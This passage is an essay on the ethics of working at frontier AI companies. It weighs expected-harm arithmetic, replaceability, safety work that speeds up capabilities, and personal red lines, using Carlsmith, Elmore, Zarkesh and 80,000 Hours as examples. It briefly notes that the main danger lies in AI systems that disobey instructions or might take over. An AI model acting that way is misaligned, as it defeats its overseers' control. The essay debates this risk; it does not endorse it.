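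Joshua Achiam, who had defended Altman's honesty, called Robinson's central criticism "substantial and correct". He thought practices that had worked a year earlier were no longer enough for the new models. Another OpenAI employee, who posts as roon, called iterative deployment a massive success because it may be how the industry learns that going further is too dangerous. Miles Brundage, who once helped to popularise the idea and now regrets it, said that a company has to release something to find the problems that only appear in use. But releasing a model with flaws the company already knows about, he argued, speeds up the launch without teaching anyone much.

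OpenAI's culture had drawn a similar complaint before. When Jan Leike resigned as its head of alignment in May 2024, he said that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Two senior people made much the same charge more than two years apart, so a personal grievance is a less likely explanation. But because Altman ran the company throughout, their agreement does not show whether the problem lies in its culture or in his character. Robinson himself blurs the two when he writes that humility does not come easily to people who owe their success to great confidence (quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*). An industry that rewards boldness will promote bold people, who will hire others like themselves.

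Better leaders may not be enough to make AI development safe. In thezvi's conversations, Anthropic's technical staff have shown more understanding of the danger than staff at other companies, and he credits the company's deliberate effort. But he also meets people there who assume the company will muddle through because it is better run than its competitors. He thinks even the culture Robinson wants would not be enough for superintelligence.

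Culture helped make airports and nuclear plants careful, but so did regulators, who can ground an aircraft or close a reactor. That power gives managers a reason to listen when an engineer asks for more time. Robinson draws the same lesson from his own job, where he and his colleagues were "so busy sprinting" that they rarely got to consider big changes. He now thinks stronger incentives have to come from outside the company.

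An employee who stays can look at what happens when a safety team says it needs two more weeks before a launch. If the company never delays the launch, she has learned something about the risk she is helping to impose, even if she can't tell whether to blame the chief executive, the competition or her colleagues' habits.

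## What one employee's work adds to the risk

Suppose Ruth concludes that her company is running a serious risk and that its leaders won't slow down. Thousands of other people work there, and nearly all of the danger would remain if she left. How much her work adds to the danger depends on what her job involves and what would happen if she stopped doing it.

### Describing a job by what it does

Ruth can judge her contribution to the risk by how directly her job advances AI capabilities, how scarce her skill is, whether anyone could undo her work, and how much credibility it lends the company, rather than by her job title.

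The careers charity 80,000 Hours thinks that building larger models and training them on more data speeds up progress the most (*Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, 2023). It ranks work on finished models, such as fine-tuning them for a product, lower. That ranking dates from a 2024 revision and now looks doubtful, because developers have since gained a lot from reinforcement learning after pretraining. The charity also thinks that most jobs in sales, recruitment and operations speed up progress indirectly, by making the company more successful.

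A company loses more when an employee leaves if few other people can do the job. The employee's work also matters for longer if it is hard to undo. Someone who helps publish a model for anyone to download can't take it back, whereas a company can switch off a product feature in an afternoon.

An employee can also add to the risk by lending the company credibility, which has little to do with the work itself. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its model, Claude, although he believed the technology such companies were building had a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he worried that his move would signal more approval than he felt and lead people to trust the company too much. He therefore published his disagreements with it, which should reduce the problem among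 people who read them. 80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* adds that taking a job makes it more acceptable for others to take similar ones, especially if the person has a large following.

| Job | Advances capability? | Scarce skill? | Can anyone undo it? | Lends credibility? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining lead | Directly | Very | Hardly | Some, among researchers |
| Alignment researcher | Often, as a side effect | Very | Hardly, once others know the method | A lot |
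| Security engineer | Little | Fairly | Mostly | Some |
| Spokesperson | Through money and goodwill | Less so | Partly | That is the job |
| Receptionist | Barely | No | There is little to undo | No |

Two jobs equally removed from work on the models can have quite different effects. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft does good however irresponsible the company is, but it thinks the value of communications work depends on how good the company being promoted is.

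### From a share of the work to expected deaths

Some invented numbers show what a small share can amount to. Suppose a company adds 1 percentage point to the chance that all 8 billion people die, and one engineer accounts for 0.02 per cent of that addition. A 1 per cent chance of 8 billion deaths equals 80 million deaths in expectation, so her part is:

`8,000,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.0002 = 16,000 expected deaths`

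This adds a two-in-a-million chance of death for everyone alive. Few people would worry about a risk that small to themselves, but she imposes it on everybody.

The percentage point is only the risk that the company adds. If the chance of extinction would be 10 per cent without the company and is 11 per cent with it, the engineer should start from 1 percentage point, not 11. Someone who thinks her company lowers that chance would start from a negative number.

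The calculation also assumes that someone who contributes 0.02 per cent of the work contributes 0.02 per cent of the risk. But the five-thousandth engineer probably adds less than the average one, while a researcher who finds a much better training method could add hundreds of times more. The shares needn't add up to 100 per cent either. If losing either of two people would make a project fail, each person's share of its risk is 100 per cent.

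An adviser whom 80,000 Hours quotes anonymously used a similar fraction to reach a more reassuring conclusion. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. One more researcher would increase that number by 1/6,000, so the adviser thought a worried person who joined the field would hardly speed it up. But 1/6,000 of 80 million is about 13,000. The adviser's better argument is that faster progress now reduces safety only slightly, which disputes the 80 million instead of relying on the fraction being small.

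### Whether tiny contributions count

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1981) thought it was a mistake to treat such a small contribution as zero when the stakes were high. He accepted that people might reasonably ignore odds of one in a million when only a single life is at risk. But he pointed out that hardly anyone would call a nuclear engineer irrational for worrying about the same odds when a million lives were at stake.

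His book *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has a stranger case, which the New Statesman retells. An ordinary torturer causes his victim agony by turning a dial from one to 1,000. In Parfit's variation, there are a thousand torturers and a thousand victims, and each torturer turns every victim's dial by one notch. The victims suffer the same agony, but none of them can feel the difference any one torturer makes. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly.

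Shrader-Frechette (1987) accepts that conclusion but finds his arguments for it highly questionable, including the claim that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice. An engineer can leave that dispute aside because her work changes the chance of death, which is a perceptible harm.

Shelly Kagan's 2011 paper *Do I Make a Difference?* explains how a small contribution can matter even if it usually changes nothing. Suppose a butcher orders another 25 chickens each time he has sold 25. Only one customer in 25 triggers an order, so each has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to die, or one death in expectation. An engineer's work could be similar, so proportionality doesn't require every hour of it to make the world slightly more dangerous. Most of her results may leave the company's plans unchanged, but if she has a 1 in 5,000 chance of deciding whether the whole dangerous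 project succeeds, she is again responsible for 16,000 expected deaths.

The philosopher Mark Budolfson objects that real supply chains contain slack. If the butcher throws away unsold chickens, one customer's chance of triggering an order could be far below 1/25. AI companies may have slack too. If researchers are already waiting for computing time, one more researcher will add little, unless she is better at choosing which experiments to run. So whether 16,000 is a fair estimate depends on whether a shortage of chips or of people is limiting the company, which Ruth can judge better than most outsiders.

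### "Someone else would do it"

The most common reply is that the company would hire another engineer. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (MacAskill, 2013) gave this argument its best-known form. MacAskill imagines a graduate called Sophie who could save ten lives a week as a charity worker. If she turned the job down, a slightly less efficient applicant would take it and save nine, so Sophie's taking the job saves one extra life a week.

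MacAskill, a philosopher, applies the same reasoning to harmful work. If Sophie refuses an engineering job at a petrochemical company, someone else takes it, and the company probably emits as much carbon dioxide as before. She makes nobody worse off by accepting, and she can give much of her salary to charity. He doesn't extend the argument to what he calls reprehensible careers, such as being a hit man.

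If the AI engineer's replacement would be 95 per cent as productive, she adds only the remaining 5 per cent:

`16,000 × 0.05 = 800 expected deaths`

One of Parfit's cases supports this way of counting. Four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, so each seems to deserve credit for 25 lives. But if a fifth person is ready to step in, any one of the four would do better to go elsewhere and save ten others single-handedly, because then 110 people live instead of 100. *Parfit's Ethics* (Chappell 2021) discusses the mistake of dividing up the credit as the "share-of-the-total" view. Anyone who treats the 16,000 as the engineer's own effect, when an equally good applicant is waiting, makes the same mistake.

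Still, 800 expected deaths is a lot, and a job that adds them fails MacAskill's own condition. He says Sophie's job in the oil industry harms nobody as long as she does no more damage than her replacement would. He thinks she would meet this condition because she cares about the climate and the typical engineer does not. But he also assumes that charities tend to hire whoever is best at the work. If oil companies do the same, Sophie will probably be better than her replacement at producing oil. An AI company certainly tries to hire the researchers who will improve its models most, so the person it chose probably adds more risk than the runner-up would have.

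It also matters who gets hurt. Extinction would kill the same people whichever engineer took the job. But a cyberattack using a model built by a different engineer might hurt different people, so an engineer who takes the job could make some people worse off even if the total harm is the same. MacAskill compares this to speculating on wheat, where each trader changes which poor people suffer. He thinks the trading is justified only if it does much more good than harm and the harm is an unintended side effect.

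Donations could provide that good. If a charity can save a life for $5,000, offsetting 800 expected deaths would cost $4 million, which some senior researchers could afford. Offsetting 16,000 would cost $80 million. An engineer who keeps her salary can't use this argument. Being replaceable weakens a reason against taking the job without giving her a reason to take it.

A blog post from the Oxford Uehiro Centre questions such offsetting in finance, quoting a Wall Street veteran who says the people behind mortgage securitisation could not undo the damage even by donating everything they had ever made. The post also points out that people conveniently feel wholly responsible for the good they do but share responsibility for the harm with everyone else.

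### How good the replacement would be

Two years after the paper appeared, 80,000 Hours, which MacAskill had co-founded, apologised for overselling the idea. In *'Replaceability' isn't as important as you might think (or we've suggested)* (2015), it admitted that it had sometimes used a misleadingly simple version as a partial defence of harmful jobs. A company might not be able to fill the post at the same salary, and its top candidate is often much better than the next. Even if replaceability halves the harm someone does in a very harmful job, the remaining harm is still large.

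These points are easy to add to the example. Let *p* be the chance that the company fills the job, and *q* the replacement's productivity as a fraction of the engineer's own. Then:

`expected deaths = 16,000 × (1 − p × q)`

| Assumption | p | q | Expected deaths she adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody replaces her | 0 | – | 16,000 |
| Someone nearly as good does | 1 | 0.95 | 800 |
| Someone clearly weaker does | 1 | 0.8 | 3,200 |
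| Someone nearly as good, but the job may stay empty | 0.7 | 0.95 | 5,360 |
| Someone better does | 1 | 1.1 | −1,600 |

The last row means that an engineer reduces the risk if she keeps a better one out of the job. MacAskill mentions Oskar Schindler, who, while saving his Jewish workers, deliberately ran his munitions factories less efficiently than another manager would have.

A 30 per cent chance that the post would stay empty without the engineer increases the engineer's contribution almost sevenfold, so anyone arguing about replaceability needs evidence about hiring. 80,000 Hours thinks that the high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest a serious shortage of talent. Even if somebody else fills the post six months later, the developer goes without that work for six months. But if models can do more of the research, some scarce skills may not stay scarce for long.

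One person's decision about a job also starts a chain of replacements, which Todd (2012) calls the Iteration Effect in *Which ethical careers make a difference?* If Ruth turns down a job and the company hires a researcher from a rival, the rival needs someone too. The AI industry has as many researchers as before if the chain ends with a physicist who would otherwise have stayed in a university, but one fewer if it ends with a post nobody can fill. In the second case, the effect of her refusal could be much closer to 16,000 than to 800, even though the job she refused was empty for only a week.

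### When safety work makes things worse

Safety work aims to reduce the danger, but some critics say that much of it helps companies build more powerful models or gives them an excuse to do so.

The usual example of enabling is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. It is widely considered an alignment technique and has helped to control models, according to 80,000 Hours, but it has arguably sped up the whole field. Sales of better-behaved models pay for the next ones. Tests for dangerous abilities can also give engineers a score to improve, and research into how models work internally may suggest ways to make them more efficient.

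Safety work can increase the risk if a safeguard or a reassuring test persuades executives to release a model they would otherwise have held back. Suppose a model has a 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and a safeguard cuts this to 1 per cent. The safeguard reduces the risk by one percentage point if the company would have released the model anyway, but raises it from zero to 1 per cent if the company would otherwise never have released it. In this example, the safeguard reduces the overall risk only if the chance that the company would have held the model back without it is below 50 per cent.

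Partial safeguards are therefore more likely to backfire at a company that would stop without them. A safety researcher may do more good under leaders who would have gone ahead regardless, provided they use what she builds. The example leaves out what rivals would do, and if a careful company waits, one of them may release a worse model.

In the earlier example, suppose a safety researcher removes 0.03 per cent of the risk that the company adds, but also speeds up capabilities enough to add back 0.01 per cent. If nobody else would have done her job, she saves 16,000 lives in expectation. If the two figures were swapped, she would cause 16,000 deaths in expectation. Either total falls to 800 if her replacement would have had 95 per cent of both effects. A safety researcher who tells her capabilities colleagues that they are replaceable therefore has to accept that the same may be true of her.

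But her replacement might differ from her in values as well as skill. If he sped up capabilities just as much but removed only 0.01 per cent of the risk, his two effects would cancel out, and all 16,000 of the lives she saves would be lost if she left. Replaceability is therefore a weaker argument in jobs where the employee's values matter.

80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research still reduces risk on balance, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research does. Carlsmith thinks parts of the AI safety community have been too careful to avoid speeding up capabilities. Neither has measured how much alignment research reduces risk or speeds up capabilities, and it is hard to see how anyone could do so precisely. Carlsmith offers a more useful starting assumption, which is that employees should expect to strengthen whatever their institution is already doing unless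 their particular work pushes in another direction. An alignment researcher may be able to show that hers does. She could check whether product teams adopt her methods faster than safety teams do, and whether a worrying result of hers has ever changed a release.

### Why the number doesn't settle blame

If all 5,000 people in the example are replaceable in the same way, each adds 800 expected deaths, for a total of 4 million. But the company adds 80 million. The individual figures leave out the other 76 million because the company could replace any one engineer but not its whole workforce at once. If everyone left together, the risk would fall by far more than 4 million expected deaths.

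Companies reason about one another in the same way. Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to develop superintelligence is that somebody else might do it anyway. He also thinks a wiser world would let no company try. The race would continue even if every developer were right about its rivals.

Parfit at first tried to deal with such gaps by arguing that an act that makes no difference by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, says this argument rests mainly on intuitions about overdetermined harms, as when two people shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him. But Parfit withdrew the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), writing that "the mistake was mine". Kutz avoids the gap by holding people responsible for what they intentionally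 join in, whatever difference they make.

An engineer who rejects that because she thinks only consequences matter should be less than certain of her view. In a survey that 80,000 Hours reports, only about 24 per cent of professional philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. Most of the alternatives forbid harming someone even if another person would have done it anyway. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a hitman who is about to shoot a man, where it is still wrong for someone else to shoot the victim first.

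Expected deaths also don't measure most of what blame depends on. Ruth and a colleague could each add 800 expected deaths even if she had read the alarming test results and the company had deceived him. The figure would be the same if one had joined out of greed and the other to pay for a child's medical treatment.

Bernard Williams's chemist, George, is the classic case of someone who has a reason to refuse a job even though refusing makes things worse. George opposes chemical weapons and is offered a job at a factory that makes them. If he declines, someone else will take the job and pursue it with far more zeal. Williams thought that telling George to accept because it would mean fewer weapons ignored his integrity, since he would have to spend his days working against his deepest commitments.

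MacAskill accepts this about George but thinks few career choices are like his. Many people have no deep commitment against the industry they are considering, and others have one based on a mistake about what the job would achieve. Friedrich Engels hated working for a capitalist firm, but he did it to pay for Karl Marx's research, and MacAskill thinks this showed more integrity than refusing would have.

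Ruth has less excuse for accepting the job than George would have had. His refusal would have led to more chemical weapons, whereas hers would probably slow her company down a little, so her conscience and the consequences both give her reason to refuse. A colleague who sincerely believes the company makes catastrophe less likely is more like Engels, and may be wrong about the company without betraying anything he cares about. George's case should most trouble an engineer who tells her friends that nobody should build these systems but keeps building them because someone else would if she stopped.

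## Joining or staying to make the company safer

Making an AI company safer may be a better reason to work there than the fact that somebody else would take the job. If an employee can make the company less dangerous than it would be without her, that benefit might justify her contribution to its other work. Many people who fear AI give this reason for working at a frontier developer, though good pay also gives them a motive to believe it.

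### What an insider can do

Safety researchers at a developer can study the newest models before outsiders see them, with more computing power than a university could afford. Staff who write the company's safety procedures can talk to the people who will have to follow them. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic in 2025, told Wiblin that some ways of reducing the risk are open only to a company with competitive models. For example, a leading company can show its rivals that a safeguard works without ruining the product. Karnofsky thinks outside groups have their own advantages and can achieve as much. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic through his wife, who is its president.

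An insider's influence doesn't have to be large to outweigh the harm. In the earlier example, the company adds 80 million expected deaths, and one engineer accounts for 16,000 of them if nobody replaces her. Persuading the company to cut its added risk by a tenth would save 8 million lives in expectation, so a 1 in 500 chance of persuading it would balance her contribution:

`8,000,000 × 0.002 = 16,000`

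Most senior researchers would probably put their chances higher than that. But if all 5,000 employees really had a 1 in 500 chance, we would expect about ten such cuts, which together would remove roughly two thirds of the risk the company adds. An employee who sees nothing like this should suspect that many colleagues overestimate their influence, and that she may too.

### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

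Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risk, before he moved to Anthropic. In his public explanation of the move, he accepts much of what the company's critics say. He thought Anthropic might well cause human extinction or play an important part in it, and he wanted everyone who works there to face that possibility.

He also thought nobody had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. In his view, the best available plan relies on the problem being easier than it looks, or on weaker AI systems doing a great deal of safety research very quickly. People would struggle to check that research, and would be doing it under intense commercial pressure. Working out this plan in detail over much of the previous year had made him more pessimistic.

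Carlsmith took the job to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to the work. A serious objection is that most of the danger comes from AI systems that disobey their instructions, so better instructions won't help much. The hard part is building a system that complies with even a simple instruction such as "do not take over the world". Carlsmith gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying. He also expected to learn how AI development works in practice, after years of writing about it from a distance.

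He believed, without much confidence, that Anthropic did more good than harm. It seemed unusually likely to do useful things such as publishing alignment research and supporting regulation, and he felt worse about the AI industry when he imagined it without Anthropic. He saw a weakness in this test, since Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company didn't exist, and that might be better or worse. He was also wary of any argument that relied on the company doing the right thing at a crippling commercial cost.

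He did not think that a company being harmful settled whether someone should work there. He knew people doing safety work at companies he thought more likely to be harmful than Anthropic, and he believed they were right to be there. This is reasonable, but it justifies only people whose own work reduces the risk, and not an engineer at the same company who trains larger models.

Carlsmith conceded that Anthropic may already employ too many of the people who work on AI safety. They could come to think alike, become reluctant to criticise the company, or all be in the wrong place if it fails. He accepted that he was adding to this problem, but rejected the view that worried people should work only on restraining developers from outside, because a slowdown mainly provides time that somebody has to use to make AI safe.

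Before joining Anthropic, he negotiated what he would be free to say. The company has to approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can otherwise write freely about AI as long as he makes clear that he speaks for himself. He also keeps the communications team informally updated on what he plans to write. He knew that social pressure and confidential information might still inhibit him, and he said he would see it as a strong reason to leave if the job stopped him from writing as he wanted.

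Shares in the company were a harder problem. One reader objected that somebody who helps judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real but said he would accept the shares for now. He wanted the money partly for donations, and partly for his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose their value, and said he might give them up later. His reply is candid, but he would be relying on his own judgement to notice when the shares had begun to affect it.

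Carlsmith said he would leave if he concluded that working at Anthropic was a mistake, although he thought he was more likely to leave for better work elsewhere. He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wished he were more confident that it would do so. He did not say what would show that this time had come, and readers asked him about it.

Karnofsky has partly answered a similar question, speaking only for himself. He declined to name a level of capability at which he would stop, but said he would want no part of developing an AI system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If the signs were unclear, he would ask what a pause could achieve, such as whether it would prompt regulation or just make people laugh at the company. A chief executive may have to judge the situation when it arises, but an employee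 who leaves the whole decision until then will make it with her shares and friendships at stake.

### What 80,000 Hours now advises

80,000 Hours published its advice on working at frontier AI companies in June 2023 and substantially revised it in August 2024, because events since then had made it more worried about such jobs. Its revised recommendation is "it's complicated". It thinks some of these jobs, especially in alignment research, information security and the design of safety policies, are among the best available for reducing the risks from AI, while others might be extremely harmful. It suggests avoiding work that mainly speeds up progress towards very powerful AI while nobody knows how to build it safely.

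The charity allows for exceptions. It might be right to help an unusually responsible company stay ahead of reckless ones. Slowing down now could also make later progress more dangerous, because the supply of computing power would keep growing and somebody could then use it all at once. Both arguments could help justify Ruth's pretraining work, but the first applies only if her company is clearly more responsible than its rivals, and the second is speculative. Some people who disagree with the charity think it is never acceptable to speed up AI while there is no plan to make it safe.

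The charity says the hope of changing a company's culture can be a bonus but should not be a big reason for taking a job there. Ruth therefore can't rely on speaking up for safety in meetings to justify work that mainly speeds up AI. She would have a better case if she moved to testing models for dangerous behaviour. The charity also points to the growing number of safety jobs at government institutes, nonprofits and universities, so an applicant should compare a job at the company with those as well as with doing nothing.

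One of the main examples it cites of a company's good influence is Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy, as having influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to create similar frameworks. That may well be true, but the example is weaker now because Anthropic has since dropped the policy's commitment to pause. Someone who joined in 2024 to support that policy now has to work out whether her reason for being there still applies.

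### The charge of selling out

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, thinks even the revised advice is far too permissive. In April 2025, her *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (Elmore, 2025) told people at frontier developers to "wake up and quit". In 2016 she thought it made sense to put safety-minded people into OpenAI while it was small enough for them to shape its culture. She thinks ChatGPT ended that chance by showing how valuable the products were. She argues that one newcomer can't change a company with a thousand employees and obligations to investors, and that working there can change the newcomer.

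Her larger complaint is that these jobs discourage people from saying plainly that the work is dangerous, because they have signed confidentiality agreements, hope to be hired, or have friends at the companies. She thinks technical research matters less than convincing the public that it is morally unacceptable to train ever larger models before anyone knows they will be safe. That is harder to do while respected safety researchers work at the companies, because their presence makes the work look respectable.

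Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that Elmore's advice was overstated and probably harmful. In his experience, people who took these jobs did not inevitably become corrupt, and working at a developer could give them the expertise and standing to be heard. He thought society was unlikely to reach the consensus she wanted unless scientists led the way or something else changed. He also expected a pause to be harder to agree on than any past arms treaty, because AI is worth so much to the economy. Elmore answered that countries had agreed to non-proliferation treaties before, but she did not expect researchers to solve alignment in time.

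Later events partly support both of them. Coxon resigned before he spoke out, but Hubinger and Marks publicly backed much of what he said without leaving, and more than 1,300 employees signed the July letter. Working at a developer doesn't silence everyone, although it's impossible to count the people who would have spoken out if they had worked elsewhere.

A commenter asked Elmore what would happen if all the safety-minded staff left. Elmore replied that almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside them would become clearer and more effective. If so, much of the benefit of quitting depends on what people do next. A researcher who leaves to campaign for a treaty could help the cause, while one who leaves to work at a bank stops contributing to the danger but does little else to reduce it. Stigma might also drive out the most conscientious employees first, since they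 care most about what critics think of them.

Some critics object more to Anthropic than to the people who join it. They argue that founding a "safety-first" competitor that then competed on capabilities lost the world so much time that nothing the company did later could make up for it. If they are right, Carlsmith can still defend his own role but would have to give up his belief that Anthropic does more good than harm. Their argument is hard to test because nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic.

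### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

Shaya Zarkesh, a researcher, left Anthropic around September 2026, partly because he was no longer sure that the company made the world better. IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈* describes the open letter he published to his former colleagues on 1 December. He argued that Anthropic keeps advancing the frontier largely because it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. He feared that this gave people there an incentive to view competitors' intentions negatively, especially Altman's.

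An Anthropic engineer who thinks OpenAI is reckless can see staying ahead of it as a safety measure, and speeding up as a duty. If she came to think better of OpenAI, she would lose part of the justification for her work. Calvin's list of complaints about Anthropic, which thezvi reprints, includes the company's comment that "you can't do safety from second place". An OpenAI engineer who distrusts Anthropic can reason the same way, and each company's fear then gives the other a reason to go faster.

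Zarkesh admitted that this way of thinking had affected him. He had been frightened of OpenAI because it seemed careless about some risks, but he now thinks he was too prejudiced against Altman. While he worked at Anthropic, he called its culture a hive mind, but he did not realise that its distrust might be turning important partners into enemies. Since leaving, he has spoken to hundreds of people in the AI industry and the media, which has made him more confident that he was right to go.

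He also thinks Amodei's "race to the top" has not worked. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) reports his argument that setting an example has little effect on companies that don't trust the company setting it. He complained that Amodei had dismissed an important safety disclosure by OpenAI in a single sentence. He wants Amodei and Altman to talk more, and urged Anthropic's staff to get to know people at other companies.

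Zarkesh praised Anthropic's research, its effort to hire altruistic people, its work with politicians on regulation and the sacrifices it has made for safety, and he called Amodei a leader who cares about his staff. This praise makes it harder to dismiss the letter as the work of somebody with a grudge.

His change of heart about Altman does not rebut Murati's sworn testimony, though. An employee can be prejudiced against a rival and still have good reason to distrust him. Altman's promise to match Anthropic on outside evaluators suggests that setting an example sometimes works. But the companies may have more in common than their staff assume. Hours after Amodei announced Anthropic's delay in November, Altman and Brockman wrote that there should be limits on how far superintelligence surpasses people, according to Denar's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот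 развој*. Anyone who stays at Anthropic because they believe OpenAI would be worse should check that with people who work at OpenAI.

### Dirty hands

Carlsmith and Elmore agree that the technology is extremely dangerous and that no company has an adequate plan for it, but they disagree about whether a good person can work at one anyway. The philosopher Michael Walzer discussed a similar problem in his 1973 essay *Political Action: The Problem of Dirty Hands*, where he imagined a political leader who is asked to authorise the torture of a captured rebel who probably knows where bombs are hidden in apartment buildings around the city. Walzer thought the leader might be right to give the order and still be guilty of a serious moral wrong.

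This sounds contradictory, and many philosophers think it is. They say that if giving the order was right, the leader should regret having to give it but has nothing to feel guilty about. Walzer did not want people in power who could do such things with an easy conscience. The leader believes torture is wrong, and the rule against it still applies to the rebel even though breaking it was useful.

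The aid workers Lepora and Goodin discuss in the Rwandan refugee camps likewise bore some moral responsibility, even if staying was best. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left the camps in late 1994, while the Belgian and Dutch sections stayed into 1995. Evidently, people with much the same values and information can disagree about whether to stay.

Lepora and Goodin define a compromise as giving up one thing that matters on principle for another that also does. An engineer who dislikes the risk but stays for the salary is therefore not compromising in their sense. Some safety researchers would also fail their test that contributing must be the only way to achieve the greater good. A researcher whose experiments work equally well on publicly available models could do them at a university, whereas Carlsmith could hardly have shaped Claude's character from outside Anthropic.

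An employee should be careful about comparing herself to Walzer's leader, who faces an emergency and will soon know whether the rebel's information was useful. Her compromise could last for years without a visible result, and she is well paid for it. Voters can also remove the leader, whereas the people whom AI endangers did not choose her and can't dismiss her. She therefore needs better evidence than he does that her compromise is working.

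Besides feeling guilty, she should be honest about the danger and use her position to help end the situation that makes the compromise necessary, for example by supporting laws that bind every developer. Carlsmith has said publicly that no private company should be able to impose this kind of risk on everyone. But a reader pointed out that several employees of developers had signed a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it, and that Carlsmith had not. He replied that he supported the right kind of ban but wanted to think through the condition about public support. That is a fair reason to wait, but people who justify a job by the influence it gives them should expect questions about how they use that influence.

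### Setting the terms in advance

Suppose Ruth moves from pretraining to the team that tests models before release. Before she starts, she should write down the good she expects to do, the evidence that would show it is happening, the events that would make her leave, and who will hold her to it. These notes are useful only if they are specific enough for someone else to tell whether the good is happening and whether any of those events has occurred.

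| What she writes down | Too vague | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| The good she expects | "I'll make the company more careful" | "My tests will find dangers that the present ones miss, and executives will act on them" |
| The evidence | "People listen to me" | "Within a year, the company delays or changes a launch because of something I found" |
| What would end the job | "Things get really bad" | "The company releases a model that failed a serious test, or misreports my results to a regulator" |
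| Who holds her to it | "My team" | "Two friends outside the industry, who have a copy and meet me every six months" |

A commenter on Elmore's post suggested that employees set yellow lines, at which they would seriously consider leaving, as well as red lines, at which they have promised to leave. Ruth might draw a yellow line at the company halving its testing time and a red line at its releasing a model that failed a serious test. The commenter also suggested making these commitments in public, because they would then be more embarrassing to break. But executives would then know exactly how far they could go before Ruth left.

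Her friends can ask whether any of her conditions has come true, and she can answer yes or no without showing them confidential test results. It would also help if she planned to leave after two years unless she could show them the evidence she said she would have. She would then have to make a case for staying, instead of waiting for something bad enough to make her leave.

Somebody who has worked at the company for years can still work out her terms by imagining that a friend has just been offered her job. If she would tell the friend to ask for conditions that she has never set for herself, she should set them now.

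### How the terms fail

People can abandon a condition at the moment it is supposed to apply. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Kaplan said the company felt that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone", according to Fortune (2026). Ruth could say the same about any of her red lines, since one resignation will rarely stop a launch. A red line is a real condition only if she is prepared to resign even when that won't stop the model.

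An employee can also loosen her conditions gradually. Suppose she decides to leave if the company's models pose more than a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, but raises that limit by half each year. After five years it is about 7.6 per cent, although no single change seemed dramatic. Sometimes she will have a good reason to revise a condition, such as learning that a test she relied on was faulty. She should agree the change with her friends before the condition is met, because afterwards they will find it hard to tell a correction from an excuse.

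High pay makes it easier for employees to find excuses to stay. After Anthropic's share sale in November, nearly all of its 5,300 employees were millionaires, according to The Week's *Anthropic*. Developers often reward people for staying longer, and 80,000 Hours says some employees stay longer than they think they should. An employee would find it easier to leave if she lived well below her salary and saved the rest.

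Promising to give the money away may do little to reduce an employee's bias. An Anthropic employee said the company matches some donations of shares, by as much as three to one for relatively early staff. Someone who plans to save thousands of lives with her shares has an unselfish reason to want the price to rise, which could bias her as much as wanting a bigger house. Ruth would do better to sell what she can, so that the value of her savings no longer depends on the launches she is testing.

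Friends at work may influence her more than money does. Another Anthropic employee thought that his social circle, his status and his fear of hurting people's feelings affected his decisions, and that his shares hardly did. He may have underestimated the shares' influence, since people don't notice everything that influences them. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, wrote when he left that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to The Decoder.

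People who can't accept a company's decisions also tend to leave, so the colleagues who remain will usually find reasons to approve of what it does. This is why Ruth's two friends should work elsewhere. They shouldn't both campaign for a pause, though, or she will face the opposite pressure.

Influence is the easiest part of the case for joining or staying to take for granted. A commenter on Elmore's post suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence other people more than other people influence them, which can't be true of everyone. Ruth might also take credit for changes that would have happened anyway. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in. A safety researcher there could easily believe her warnings had caused the pause, but the break-in and the public reaction would explain it just as well.

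She can check by keeping a record of each time she asks for something the company would rather not do. Suppose she starts out 60 per cent confident that she has real influence, by which she means a 25 per cent chance of getting her way each time. If she has no influence, her chance is zero. After six refusals in a row, her confidence should fall to about 21 per cent:

`(0.6 × 0.75⁶) ÷ (0.6 × 0.75⁶ + 0.4) ≈ 0.21`

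Her influence would then justify only about a third as much as she thought when she took the job. Some of the refusals may have been reasonable, so she should also note whether her concerns turned out to be correct. If her record is empty because she has only suggested things everyone already wanted, she has no evidence of influence and should start by asking for something difficult.

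## Objecting from inside the company

Suppose Ruth has moved to the testing team and learns at a launch meeting that the company plans to halve testing time. She thinks this is reckless. If she says nothing, she will do the same work as before, so it is not obvious that her silence makes her more complicit.

### What silence adds

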